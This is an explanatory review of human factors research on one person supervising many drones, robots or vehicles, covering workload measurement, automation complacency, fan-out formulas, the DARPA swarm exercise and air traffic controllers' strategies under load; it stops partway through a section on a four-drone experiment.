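# Workload and automation complacency when one person supervises many robots or vehicles

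## What does supervising many robots or vehicles involve?

One person can now supervise several drones, ground robots or driverless cars at once, because the machines do most of their own steering and navigating. The supervisor watches them, makes the decisions they cannot make, and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have extensively studied two ways it fails. The supervisor may have too much to attend to, or may stop checking automation that usually works.

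In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe a simulated mission against enemy air defences in which one operator supervised four unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones). Each drone had its own route, targets and narrow time windows for reaching them. The operator had to track all four timetables, answer commanders' questions in a chat window, and change the plans when new threats or targets appeared. When one drone stopped following its plan and circled at a target, the operator took nearly five minutes to notice.

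### Supervisory control and its nested loops

A supervisor controls a vehicle through a computer. The supervisor gives commands and reads displays, while the computer runs the motors and collects sensor data. Because the supervisor intervenes only occasionally, one person has time to manage several vehicles and do other tasks.

Cummings and Mitchell divide the work of running a drone into three nested loops. The innermost, guidance and motion, keeps the aircraft stable and in the air. The middle loop, navigation, covers routes, arrival times and avoiding threats and no-fly zones. In the outermost loop, mission and payload management, someone has to watch what the sensors pick up and decide what to do about it. Health monitoring, the continual check that every system is working within its normal limits, runs alongside all three.

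The outer loops depend on the inner ones, because a drone has to stay in the air to follow a route and has to follow a route to photograph or strike anything. The motion loop also needs constant attention, so a person who flies one drone by hand has little left for its navigation and sensors, let alone for a second aircraft. Before one person can manage several drones, the machines have to handle all of the motion loop and most of the navigation. This automation is necessary but not sufficient, since the operator of the circling drone lost track of it even though it flew itself without trouble. Once the inner loops are automated, the number of vehicles one person can operate, which researchers call fan-out, depends on how much attention each vehicle still needs.

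### How much the machine decides

Automation comes in degrees, usually measured on a ten-level scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the scale for remotely operated underwater machines.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
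| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

At level 5, management by consent, the machine waits for the operator's approval, so a distracted operator delays the mission. At level 6, management by exception, the machine goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, so a distracted operator lets its mistakes through. The choice between the two levels matters because someone supervising many vehicles will often be looking elsewhere.

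Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews of the American Patriot air-defence missile system typically left it in automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject a launch. The Patriot's radar also showed false targets when other Patriot batteries were nearby, and 15 seconds was too short to identify these or to establish whether an aircraft was friendly. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The chapter attributes such incidents at least partly to a poor understanding of what people can do as supervisors.

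A single level of automation seldom describes a whole vehicle. A drone may fly itself at level 10 while its software only suggests, at level 4, when to attack a target. Cummings and Mitchell fault earlier experiments for setting one level across all the control loops, because nobody could then tell which piece of automation had helped. Routine work under time pressure overwhelms the operator's memory when too little is automated, but too much automation causes the operator's skills to decay and makes it hard to see what the machine is doing or to take over when it fails.

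### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. The number of vehicles is a poor guide to it. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, distinguishes the load imposed by traffic and weather from the workload the controller experiences, because controllers adapt by spending less time on each aircraft, putting off minor tasks or handing work to a colleague. The same traffic can also strain one controller more than another because their skills differ.

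The simplest measure is the share of time busy. An analyst adds up the time that each task takes within some interval and divides by the length of the interval:

workload = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / T

If four drones each need three minutes of attention within the same ten minutes, the result is 12/10, or 120 percent, and the operator is overloaded. This calculation is useful to designers because it is easy to do in advance, but it assumes that people do one thing at a time. Two tasks may overload a person or fit together comfortably, depending on whether they compete for the same senses and the same kind of thinking. For example, a controller can talk to a pilot while scanning a radar screen, but can hardly talk while listening to a colleague. Observers who estimate busyness from what they can see also miss mental work, because a controller puzzling over a conflict between two aircraft may not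 touch a key for a minute.

Most researchers ask the operator instead. The commonest questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA describes as the gold standard for subjective workload. After a task, or during it, the person rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the original procedure the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks from each pair the one that matters more to workload. The number of times a factor wins is its weight, w, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings, r:

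score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Many researchers now skip the weights and take a plain average.

The index has no agreed score that means "too much" workload across different tasks, and Hart (2006), one of the scale's two creators, concedes in the review *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* that the field is far from having one. Ratings shift with what the person did just before. They can also differ from performance. Someone may do a hard task well but with great effort, and people sometimes rate a dull monitoring task as very demanding although they have almost nothing to do.

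*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) lists further objections to the index. The relation between workload and ratings seems to follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. A single rating for a whole session also blends peak workload with average workload. This is a serious problem in studies of drone supervision, where an hour of quiet may surround two minutes in which many demands arise at once. Another objection is that the index treats good performance as a sign of low workload, although people under strain often keep their performance up by trying harder. The effort rating should capture some of that strain, but averaging it with the other ratings can hide it.

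Secondary tasks measure how much spare capacity operators have while doing their main job. The experimenter adds a small extra duty, such as answering questions in a chat window, and treats slow or missing answers as a sign of little spare capacity. Military operators already use chat, so the extra duty can seem natural. But this method measures workload only when a message arrives, and it may change how people do their main work. Spoken questions might also fail to detect strain that is mostly visual.

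Bodily signals provide a continuous measure of workload. As visual or mental load rises, people tend to blink less often and more briefly, and their pupils widen, though pupils also respond to light. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, shows broad changes in arousal but cannot distinguish one kind of mental load from another. The P300, a particular brain response to events, tracks mental load more closely, but researchers usually have to average it over repeated trials, which makes it awkward to use in real time. Cummings and colleagues add that all these signals are noisy and vary greatly between people, and that the equipment can make people anxious.

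These instruments often disagree. Babaei and colleagues cite several studies in which a harder task did not raise all the measures together, as it should if workload were a single quantity. They also cite a review that counted 68 definitions of workload. A rating of 60 and a busy share of 60 percent measure different things. They repeat the advice to combine ratings, performance and bodily signals, which seems sensible but will not settle what to conclude when the measures conflict.

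### Situation awareness

An operator can have time to spare and still not know what is going on. Knowing what is going on is usually called situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving the important facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, an operator supervising four drones might perceive that one has not moved along its route, understand that it has abandoned its plan rather than being in a wait for its time slot, and foresee that it will miss its next target and perhaps upset the timing of the others. An operator may reach one level but not the next, and a display that shows every position accurately may do little to help with foresight.

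Situation awareness is no easier to measure than workload. Experimenters can question operators during the task, but the questions may interrupt the work, and operators who expect them may start to watch for the answers. Operators' ratings of their own awareness reflect their judgement more than what they know. Performance is a fair substitute measure only when success depends on awareness, and an operator with good automation and some luck can perform well without it.

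### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than some standard requires, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. The definition needs a standard because an operator watching one of four drones leaves the other three unchecked. That gap in checking counts as complacency only if it is longer than it should be, given how often the automation fails and how serious a failure would be.

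Automation bias means using an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. Cummings and Mitchell describe it as a failure to look for evidence against the computer's recommendation. The operator may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the aid did not report it (an error of omission).

Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, attributes both kinds of error to automation bias and treats bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. If an operator overlooks a failing engine because no alarm sounded,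 the error could therefore count as automation bias in one study and complacency in another. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against treating complacency as the natural explanation, since many such errors may come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, and may vary with the person's skill and the design of the aid.

Overload, boredom, fatigue and complacency are different conditions, although any of them could leave a drone circling for five minutes. An overloaded operator faces more demands than they can attend to. A bored operator has too little to do. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) reported that automation was creating more jobs with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. A tired operator has lost capacity through long hours or lack of sleep, regardless of current demands. A complacent operator may be rested, alert and coping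 well with everything else, but neglects the automation because it has usually been right. These causes can combine, and a late response alone does not show which were present. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the circling drone to overload, because the operator was trying to manage all four aircraft at once and could not keep up.

### Watching and answering calls

Supervisory jobs also differ in who has to notice that something is wrong. When the job is constant watching, the operator does. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes how drone operators once had to repeatedly compare vehicle health readings with a manufacturer's checklist while also flying the mission. Nothing prompts an operator in this position to check a particular vehicle at a particular moment. Most checks find nothing wrong, and skipping one has no visible consequence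 until something fails.

In some systems, the vehicle detects a problem and asks a person for help. Remote assistance for driverless taxis, in which a distant person answers a vehicle's requests for advice without steering it, works largely this way. The person can leave a vehicle alone until it asks, but requests come in bursts, two vehicles may call at once, and the person may know almost nothing about the scene when a call begins. Porat and colleagues note that switching between tasks or video feeds can itself disorient people and add to their workload. The arrangement also relies on vehicles detecting their own problems, so a drone that circles without raising an alert would not get the person's attention.

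Many drone operators do some of both, and they also direct missions. Porat and colleagues use "supervising" for monitoring the health of the aircraft and "controlling" for managing the mission and the payload. So a claim that one person can handle a dozen vehicles means little unless it specifies which of these jobs the person was doing.

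## How many robots or vehicles can one person handle?

The standard way to estimate fan-out is to compare neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, with interaction time, which is how long the operator must spend on it each time it needs attention. An operator has time for other robots when interaction time is short and neglect time is long.

### Neglect time and interaction time

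Suppose that each robot runs for 90 seconds before it needs help, and that helping it takes 15 seconds. The operator serves one robot and leaves it. In the next 90 seconds there is time to serve 90/15 = 6 others, and then the original robot needs attention again. Six others plus the original make seven. In general, with neglect time NT and interaction time IT:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives the formula this way for identical robots that work independently.

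With seven robots, the operator in this example is busy all the time, because seven interactions take 105 seconds, exactly one robot's full cycle of neglect and interaction. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance suffered badly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. To stay below that, the operator could supervise only four robots, because five would keep them busy 71 percent of the time.

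Neglect time also depends on how far a robot's performance is allowed to fall. Expected performance falls while the operator attends to something else, almost at once if the operator drives the robot by hand and hardly at all if the robot is fully autonomous. Neglect time ends when performance drops below a threshold that someone has to set. A stricter threshold shortens neglect time and reduces fan-out, as does a more cluttered environment. Any claim that one person can run seven robots therefore depends on a decision, often unstated, about how badly a robot may perform before it counts as needing help.

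For teams of different robots, Crandall and colleagues test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve the rest of the team. One demanding machine can therefore make the whole team fail. If a drone can go only 30 seconds without attention and three ground robots need 15 seconds each, the team fails this test even if the ground robots could run alone for ten minutes. The test is stricter than necessary, since a sensible operator would return to the drone between ground robots.

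### Activity time

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, use a slightly different formula:

fan-out = AT / IT

Activity time, AT, is how long a robot keeps making effective progress after a command, whether or not the operator is watching it. Neglect time covers only the period when the operator's attention is elsewhere. The two are related by the overlap, O, which is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working:

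AT = O × IT + NT

A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so its overlap is close to 1. A factory robot stands idle while a technician sets it up, so its overlap is 0. In the earlier example, if the robots keep working during each interaction, activity time is 105 seconds and fan-out is 7, as before. If they stand still, activity time is 90 seconds and fan-out is 6. Fan-out falls by one because the activity-time formula includes the robot being served only if it is working, whereas the neglect-time formula always includes it.

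Olsen and Wood switched to activity time because neglect time proved hard to measure. They had put simulated robots in random places with random goals and timed how long the robots ran. These times were much longer than the neglect times in actual use, because people redirected robots before they reached a dead end and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Interaction time was even harder to measure, since most of the interaction is mental, so they estimated interaction effort from fan-out instead. They gave each person more robots than anyone could use, took the average number of active robots as the fan-out, and divided activity time by it. If the formula holds, robots that differ in intelligence but have identical controls should all give the same interaction effort.

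They tested this with races for cash prizes, because earlier volunteers had often taken their pay without trying very hard. Eight people at a time searched simulated mazes for 10 targets with 18 robots. The average fan-out varied widely:

| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
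| Plans a way around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

In the first set of races, activity time more than tripled from the simplest robot to the most sophisticated, but interaction effort stayed close to 3 for all of them, as the formula implies. The results did not fit the formula on the smaller display, where the simplest robots took noticeably more effort than the others. This was apparently because people were steering little more than one robot at a time and the task had become a different one.

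### Where waiting comes from

Both formulas leave out the time that a robot needing help spends without it. Cummings and Mitchell add this wait time, WT, to the denominator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If every robot in the example waits 15 seconds before each interaction, the result is 90/30 + 1 = 4 robots instead of 7. Cummings and Mitchell call even this figure an upper limit rather than a prediction.

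Some waiting comes from queues, because people can work through only one complex problem at a time. When two robots need help at the same time, one has to wait until the operator finishes helping the other. Displays that order the queue may shorten the most harmful waits, but they cannot prevent queues from forming.

Switching attention also causes delay. An operator who turns to a robot has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong, and the robot's performance may keep falling meanwhile. Cummings and Mitchell count this delay as part of interaction time. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to grow with the team, because more robots mean more monitoring and switching. One of their races gives some support for this. When they made the bouncing robots faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53.

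The operator may also fail to notice that a robot needs help, as with the drone that circled for nearly five minutes. These lapses caused the most waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone simulation. When they included wait times, their estimates of fan-out fell by up to 67 percent. Management by exception, which leaves the operator only a veto, should remove most of the queues and decision delays, but problems that operators had not noticed still cut the estimate by 36 percent. More automation can therefore shorten the queue without helping the operator notice problems sooner.

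The wait-time formula probably underestimates how many robots one person can handle. While one robot waits, the operator is working on another, whose interaction time the formula already includes. Adding the wait time counts some of the same minutes twice.

### Predicting the performance of larger teams

Designers want to use measurements from one team to predict how a larger or smaller one will do. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether the formulas allow this. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots through a maze. They had eight minutes to bring out as many objects as they could and get every robot out before the maze blew up. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for inspecting a camera image. The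 score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

The number of objects brought out of the maze rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, although they tended to reach objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams did. Crandall and Cummings put the actual fan-out at four to six robots.

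They then calculated the fan-out that each formula predicted from measurements at each team size. The neglect-time formula's prediction rose with the size of the team measured, and it was right only when the measurements came from six or eight robots. The activity-time method had the same fault. The wait-time formula's predictions were similar for every team size, but all were too low. Another method, which also used the robots' measured performance, predicted a fan-out of three from most team sizes and five from the six-robot team.

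The main problem was neglect time, which is how long a robot goes without attention. People with two robots had time to spare and changed a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. People with eight sent each robot farther and left it alone until it arrived. Neglect time thus depends partly on how much attention the operator has to spare. A designer who tested a two-robot prototype and applied the neglect-time formula would have underestimated what the same operator could do with six. Interaction time was slightly shorter in the larger teams, though Olsen and Wood expected it to grow.

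Crandall and Cummings had more success when they stopped using a single ratio. They modelled how robots performed with and without attention, which robots the operators chose to serve and how long they took to choose, then used these models to simulate thousands of missions. The predictions followed the real trends in objects collected and robots lost, but were slightly pessimistic. They were less accurate for team sizes far from the one measured, partly because operators with larger teams less often served the robot that most needed it. The simulated robots also always had their exact location, which real robots do not, so the range of four to six applies to this maze game and may not hold elsewhere.

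Performance does not usually collapse at the fan-out limit. *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* (Sycara and Lewis) cites experiments in which performance per robot declined smoothly as teams grew. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) models operator capacity on a similar pattern, in which each extra vehicle adds less to total output until adding more reduces it.

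### How effort grows with team size

The fan-out formulas assume that every robot needs its own share of attention, which is true of only some work. Sycara and Lewis classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n, borrowing the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms.

The operator's effort is constant, written O(1), when one command serves the whole group. An operator who outlines a search area on a map does the same work for ten drones as for a hundred, if the drones can divide the area themselves. Effort is proportional to the number of robots, written O(n), when the robots work independently and each needs its own decisions, such as approving a target or identifying a disaster victim. The formulas describe this case, which has the practical advantage that a second operator can take over half the robots.

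Robots that the operator must coordinate are much harder to supervise than independent ones, and the effort grows faster than the number of robots. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then go back to the first. If every robot had to fit its movements to every other, four robots would make 6 pairs to coordinate and eight would make 28. Interaction time would rise with each robot added, so a fan-out measured on independent robots would be far too high for coordinated ones.

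Commanding a swarm as a single unit avoids this problem, but the swarm is hard to redirect because designers fix most of its behaviour in advance. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm gather information. In open terrain they did worse than a simple algorithm written for the task, but in cluttered and walled environments they did better, as long as they could select groups of robots and change what those groups were doing. So people helped most where one command for the whole swarm was not enough, which is also where their effort starts to grow with the number of robots.

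### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence that one person can command a very large group of robots comes from a military field exercise in November 2021. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town, as part of OFFSET, its programme on urban swarms. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer with a plain yes.

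The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model, with the drones and ground robots moving through it. Most orders covered many vehicles. A prepared mission plan could send out dozens at once, and the commander could order a survey of a building without naming any drones, because the software picked suitable ones nearby. The commander could also choose vehicles individually, so in Sycara and Lewis's terms, the job could switch from nearly constant effort to proportional effort within minutes.

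Adams and colleagues monitored two commanders over 12 shifts. Rain moved four of the shifts into a hotel, where all the vehicles were simulated. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and every five seconds an algorithm combined the readings into a workload estimate. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were 60 or higher, which counted as overload, and none was low enough to count as underload.

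Overload did not rise and fall with the number of vehicles. On 17 November, one commander was overloaded for 4 minutes and 15 seconds, the longest continuous spell in the study. The mobile network had been failing, the team had just restarted with only 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders by hand. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles under orders, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. The day before, while important visitors watched, this commander had stepped in early to free drones that were blocking one another, instead of following the usual practice of letting them sort themselves out. Overload made up 16 percent of the estimates during the 35-minute visit and under 5 percent afterwards.

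The commanders' accounts are consistent with this. One felt "red lined" when having to pick vehicles individually for every order because the software could not be trusted to choose them. On one occasion, the software might have launched real drones near the safety crew when the commander wanted only simulated ones. The same commander used the phrase "flying blind" for sending out vehicles while the position data lagged by half a minute or more.

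The 3 percent figure is uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload, which is probably a large part of this job. They used an average value from a model of a different task instead. The algorithm came from research on supervising a single aircraft. Stress, however, seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, which relied on heart rate and breathing. The commanders' own ratings, taken about every ten minutes, averaged 33 out of 100, compared with about 47 for the algorithm. The errors may partly cancel out, but these data are not enough to tell.

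The "100" in the title includes simulated vehicles. During the visit the commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles, and simulated ones brought the count to 103. On 17 November, 100 or more vehicles were under orders at one time, but all of them were simulated. The largest physical deployment, with 140 vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders. Both were developers of the system and used it for several hours a week, and other staff changed batteries, watched for safety and helped to direct the mission. The vehicles identified people and hazards by reading printed tags, which is much easier than recognising the real thing. The exercise showed that one expert can direct a very large group through high-level orders, but not that one person can look after 100 robots individually or run such a swarm without a crew.

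### When the number changes

A swarm can change size during a mission as robots fail, run low on power or join late. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, asked whether the same number of drones feels harder or easier to monitor depending on how many there were just before. Online participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a screen. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants reported its colour and then rated their workload from 1 to 7.

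In one study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from clip to clip. Compared with when the number had not changed, people tended to rate workload the same or lower after a small increase and the same or higher after a small decrease. Another 18 people saw between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. The same pattern appeared for changes of four drones but not for changes of eight or more. Small changes made little difference to accuracy, but people gave more wrong answers after large increases and fewer after large decreases.

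Hunt and colleagues think operators adapt to gradual growth and carry over some strain from a larger swarm until a big change resets them. They suggest that designers add drones in small steps and remove them in large ones, but modest differences among 34 people are weak evidence for that advice. Another possible explanation is that someone who has just answered 5 may start from 5 and adjust too little for the next clip, which would make ratings lag behind small changes in either direction. Participants also only watched, whereas, as Hunt and colleagues point out, software can do most monitoring and real operators would spend more of their time giving orders and handling unusual problems.

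### Why there is no single maximum

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared earlier experiments and found limits ranging from one to twelve vehicles per operator. An operator who handled navigation and sensors without help could manage one drone, or two with an autopilot or automatic alerts. With software that helped to navigate and proposed actions for approval, the limit was four or five. It was eight for search munitions and twelve for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which navigated entirely by themselves.

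Operators clearly handled more vehicles when there was more automation, but their jobs also differed. A cruise missile flies fast and does not return, so its operator has little to do except choose its target. The original studies mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues had to assign the levels of automation afterwards. They do not claim a theoretical maximum for any level, and add that the number of vehicles one person can handle depends on reliability, communications, the pace of the mission and the operator's training.

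The formulas show that fan-out depends on how often a vehicle needs help, how long helping it takes and how quickly the operator notices, so a number from one job is a poor guide to another. In Olsen and Wood's races, thinning out the obstacles raised fan-out from about five to nine with the same robots and controls. A robotaxi company's ratio of vehicles to remote workers likewise depends on how often the cars need help and how long each call lasts.

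Even within a single job, the maximum number of robots one person can handle depends on what counts as success. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report a simulation of armed drones that judged performance by factors including fuel use, missed targets and delays. Performance was best with two to four drones, but the model predicted a serious decline only beyond about five, so the maximum depends on whether the aim is the best result or a tolerable one. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, larger teams brought out more objects but left more robots behind, so the best team size depended on what a robot was worth.

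## What do operators do when they have too much to attend to?

An operator with too much to attend to can work faster, leave something undone, or find an easier way to do the work. Air traffic controllers start using easier methods before they are overloaded. This finding has encouraged the broader claim that people who manage many agents simplify their behaviour into routines.

"Routine" can mean at least four things here. A skilled habit is a sequence of actions that practice has made almost automatic, such as the keystrokes for handing an aircraft to the next controller. A fixed checking order is a regular path the operator's eyes follow from one vehicle or display to the next. Load shedding means dropping some vehicles or tasks to manage the rest. The fourth meaning is accepting the first workable plan instead of looking for the best one. A busy operator may do all four within a few minutes,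 but they have different causes and fail in different ways.

### Cheaper methods as traffic rises

The best-known evidence concerns air traffic control. Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, argued that a controller can usually do the same task in several ways, some of which take less effort. As traffic rises, controllers increasingly use the easier methods. They also relax some of their own standards, giving up secondary aims to protect the main one. For example, a controller might look for the shortest route for each of five aircraft, but only try to keep them apart when there are fifteen.

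Sperandio had found the same thing in an earlier experiment, published in 1971. When traffic was light, controllers considered each aircraft's performance, the geography and the flight levels (assigned altitudes). As traffic grew, they considered fewer of these, until they looked only at the flight levels. This shortcut is sensible, because two aircraft that stay at different levels cannot collide, whatever their speeds.

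Controllers can limit the rise in their workload by switching to a quicker method when traffic increases. Suppose a controller spends three minutes on each of ten aircraft in an hour, and so is busy 50 percent of the time. Twenty aircraft handled the same way would fill the hour. If the controller switches to a method that takes two minutes per aircraft, they are busy 67 percent of the time, so workload measured as time busy rises by only a third while traffic doubles. Workload therefore depends on the method, and the choice of method also depends on workload. Sperandio thought that controllers use this feedback to delay overload and make it less abrupt.

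Switching to easier methods can only delay the rise in workload. Once the controller is using the easiest acceptable method, the time per aircraft stops falling and workload again rises in step with traffic. A controller who seems comfortable with twenty aircraft may therefore have no easier method left for the twenty-first. Sperandio suggested that researchers treat changes of method as an indirect measure of load, and these changes might reveal how much spare capacity a controller has when ratings do not.

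The same reasoning applies to fan-out, because interaction time is the robot supervisor's equivalent of time per aircraft. Crandall and Cummings found slightly shorter interaction times in their larger robot teams, as one would expect from Sperandio's account, but they did not examine whether people had changed their methods.

The National Research Council adds that controllers may change methods to keep their performance acceptable, not only to make their work feel easier. They can also reduce the traffic by spacing aircraft farther apart, holding them in a stack or keeping them out of the sector, which makes some aircraft wait. The same controller may use one of these strategies on one occasion but not on another, so the tendency Sperandio described is common but not regular enough to predict what a particular person will do on a particular day.

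### Later studies of controllers

If air traffic controllers regulate their own workload, a count of the demands on them should predict their workload ratings only loosely. *Investigating Sources of Mental Workload* (Sanderson, Mooij and Neal, 2007) reports this result for 21 professional controllers who worked three half-hour sessions in an Australian simulator and rated their workload every two minutes. A measure of task load explained 38 percent of the variation in the ratings, and adjusting the measure to best fit the data raised this only to 40 percent. Regulation may not account for all the rest, since people use rating scales differently and the measure may have left out some demands. But when the controllers watched recordings of their own work and explained their ratings, the traffic they expected seemed to matter more than the traffic they were already talking to. A controller who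 looks ahead in this way can change methods before the extra aircraft arrive.

D'Arcy, in *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning*, reports interviews with 100 American controllers, who had nearly 18 years' experience on average. Asked how a very high workload affected their decisions, 32 said they became more cautious, 21 said they did everything faster, and 19 said they acted early instead of waiting to see what happened. Eleven mentioned using standard procedures and routes, and nine said they avoided any solution they would have to monitor afterwards.

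Greater caution can be consistent with Sperandio's claim that busy controllers relax their standards, because the standards they relax seem to concern service more than safety. Twenty-nine controllers said they refused pilots' requests that would add too much to their workload, and 30 left larger gaps between aircraft when the sector was busy. Larger gaps are safer and need checking less often. Acting early can also save effort. In a study by Krol (1971), controllers reported less workload when controlling an aircraft than when only monitoring one. Krol attributed this to controllers knowing roughly where an aircraft will be for a while after they give it an instruction.

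The interviews give less support to the idea that everybody simplifies. Under high workload, 43 controllers took the first satisfactory plan they thought of, 36 made sure to consider a few alternatives, and 21 gave answers that fitted neither category. Taking the first satisfactory plan was much more common among controllers handling airports and the airspace around them (21 out of 28) than among those at the centres that handle aircraft en route (22 out of 51). Controllers who used the two approaches did not differ in years of experience, so the time available may matter more than expertise. The controllers were also describing what they believe they do, and it is hard to notice how many alternatives one considers when very busy.

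In *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, Kraut, Mercer and colleagues observed behaviour directly, but in only two controllers, called Alpha and Zulu. Both handled identical simulated traffic bound for Atlanta and had to deliver each aircraft to a point within 25 seconds of its scheduled time. Alpha liked to build complete routes with a drawing tool, while Zulu relied more on altitude and speed changes and sometimes turned an aircraft off its route and back again.

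In the busiest of the runs that Kraut and colleagues examined, both controllers gave simple headings, which tell the pilot to fly in a given direction, more often than usual. Alpha took aircraft off their routes five times, against an average of about once per run, and Zulu did so 15 times, against an average of between four and five. A heading is quicker to give than a complete route, but the controller then has to remember to bring the aircraft back. Sperandio's account of falling effort does not bring out this later task.

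In other respects the two controllers adapted differently. Altitude instructions became a larger part of Alpha's work and a smaller part of Zulu's. On average, Alpha's aircraft flew about 17 miles beyond the minimum distance, and Zulu's flew about 12. Two experienced people under the same pressure can therefore simplify their work in different ways, but one run with two people cannot show which way is better. Kraut and colleagues also chose that run afterwards because it was demanding.

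### The four-drone experiment

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft that have pilots on board. For people supervising machines, the most detailed evidence on overload comes from Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone simulation. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment at greater length.

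The 12 participants were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each ran two half-hour missions with 19 targets. One mission contained 7 unexpected events and the other 13, including new threats, new targets, changed orders and failures that forced a drone to go home. In the harder mission, two or three of these events sometimes came within a minute of each other. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time.

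Each participant used one of four kinds of schedule support, so there were three people for each kind:

| Support | Level of automation | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | Arrival times, deadlines and the next action due, as text |
| Timeline | 2 | The same information as coloured bars |
| Forecast | 4 | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and changes to deadlines suggested |
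| Veto | 6 | The timeline, with weapons armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

Operators could ask to postpone a target's deadline, either because a drone was running late or to spread out their own work. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, and one made at the last moment was certain to fail. The score rewarded operators for destroying targets and checking the damage, and penalised them for hits on drones, late returns to base and attacks on the wrong targets.

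Scores were clearly lower in the harder mission. This is the most secure result because every participant ran both missions, so each person's two scores could be compared. The type of support made no reliable difference in the easier mission. In the harder one, the group with the forecast did worst. Cummings and Mitchell report that this group scored below all three others, but in the longer account by Mitchell and colleagues, the difference was statistically reliable only against the veto group.

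Three people per group are too few to establish whether one aid is better than another. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of them every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. So even if two aids were equally good, chance alone would separate the groups completely one time in ten. The experiment's statistical tests could support stronger conclusions only with assumptions about how scores are distributed, and three scores are too few to check those assumptions. One or two weak operators could account for much of the apparent effect of an aid.

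### How the forecast added to the work

The software highlighted upcoming periods when several drones would need attention at once. Its predictions for the next five minutes were usually right, but those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable. Participants knew this, yet under pressure they treated all the predictions as equally likely. They tried to smooth out the whole schedule while drones needed immediate attention.

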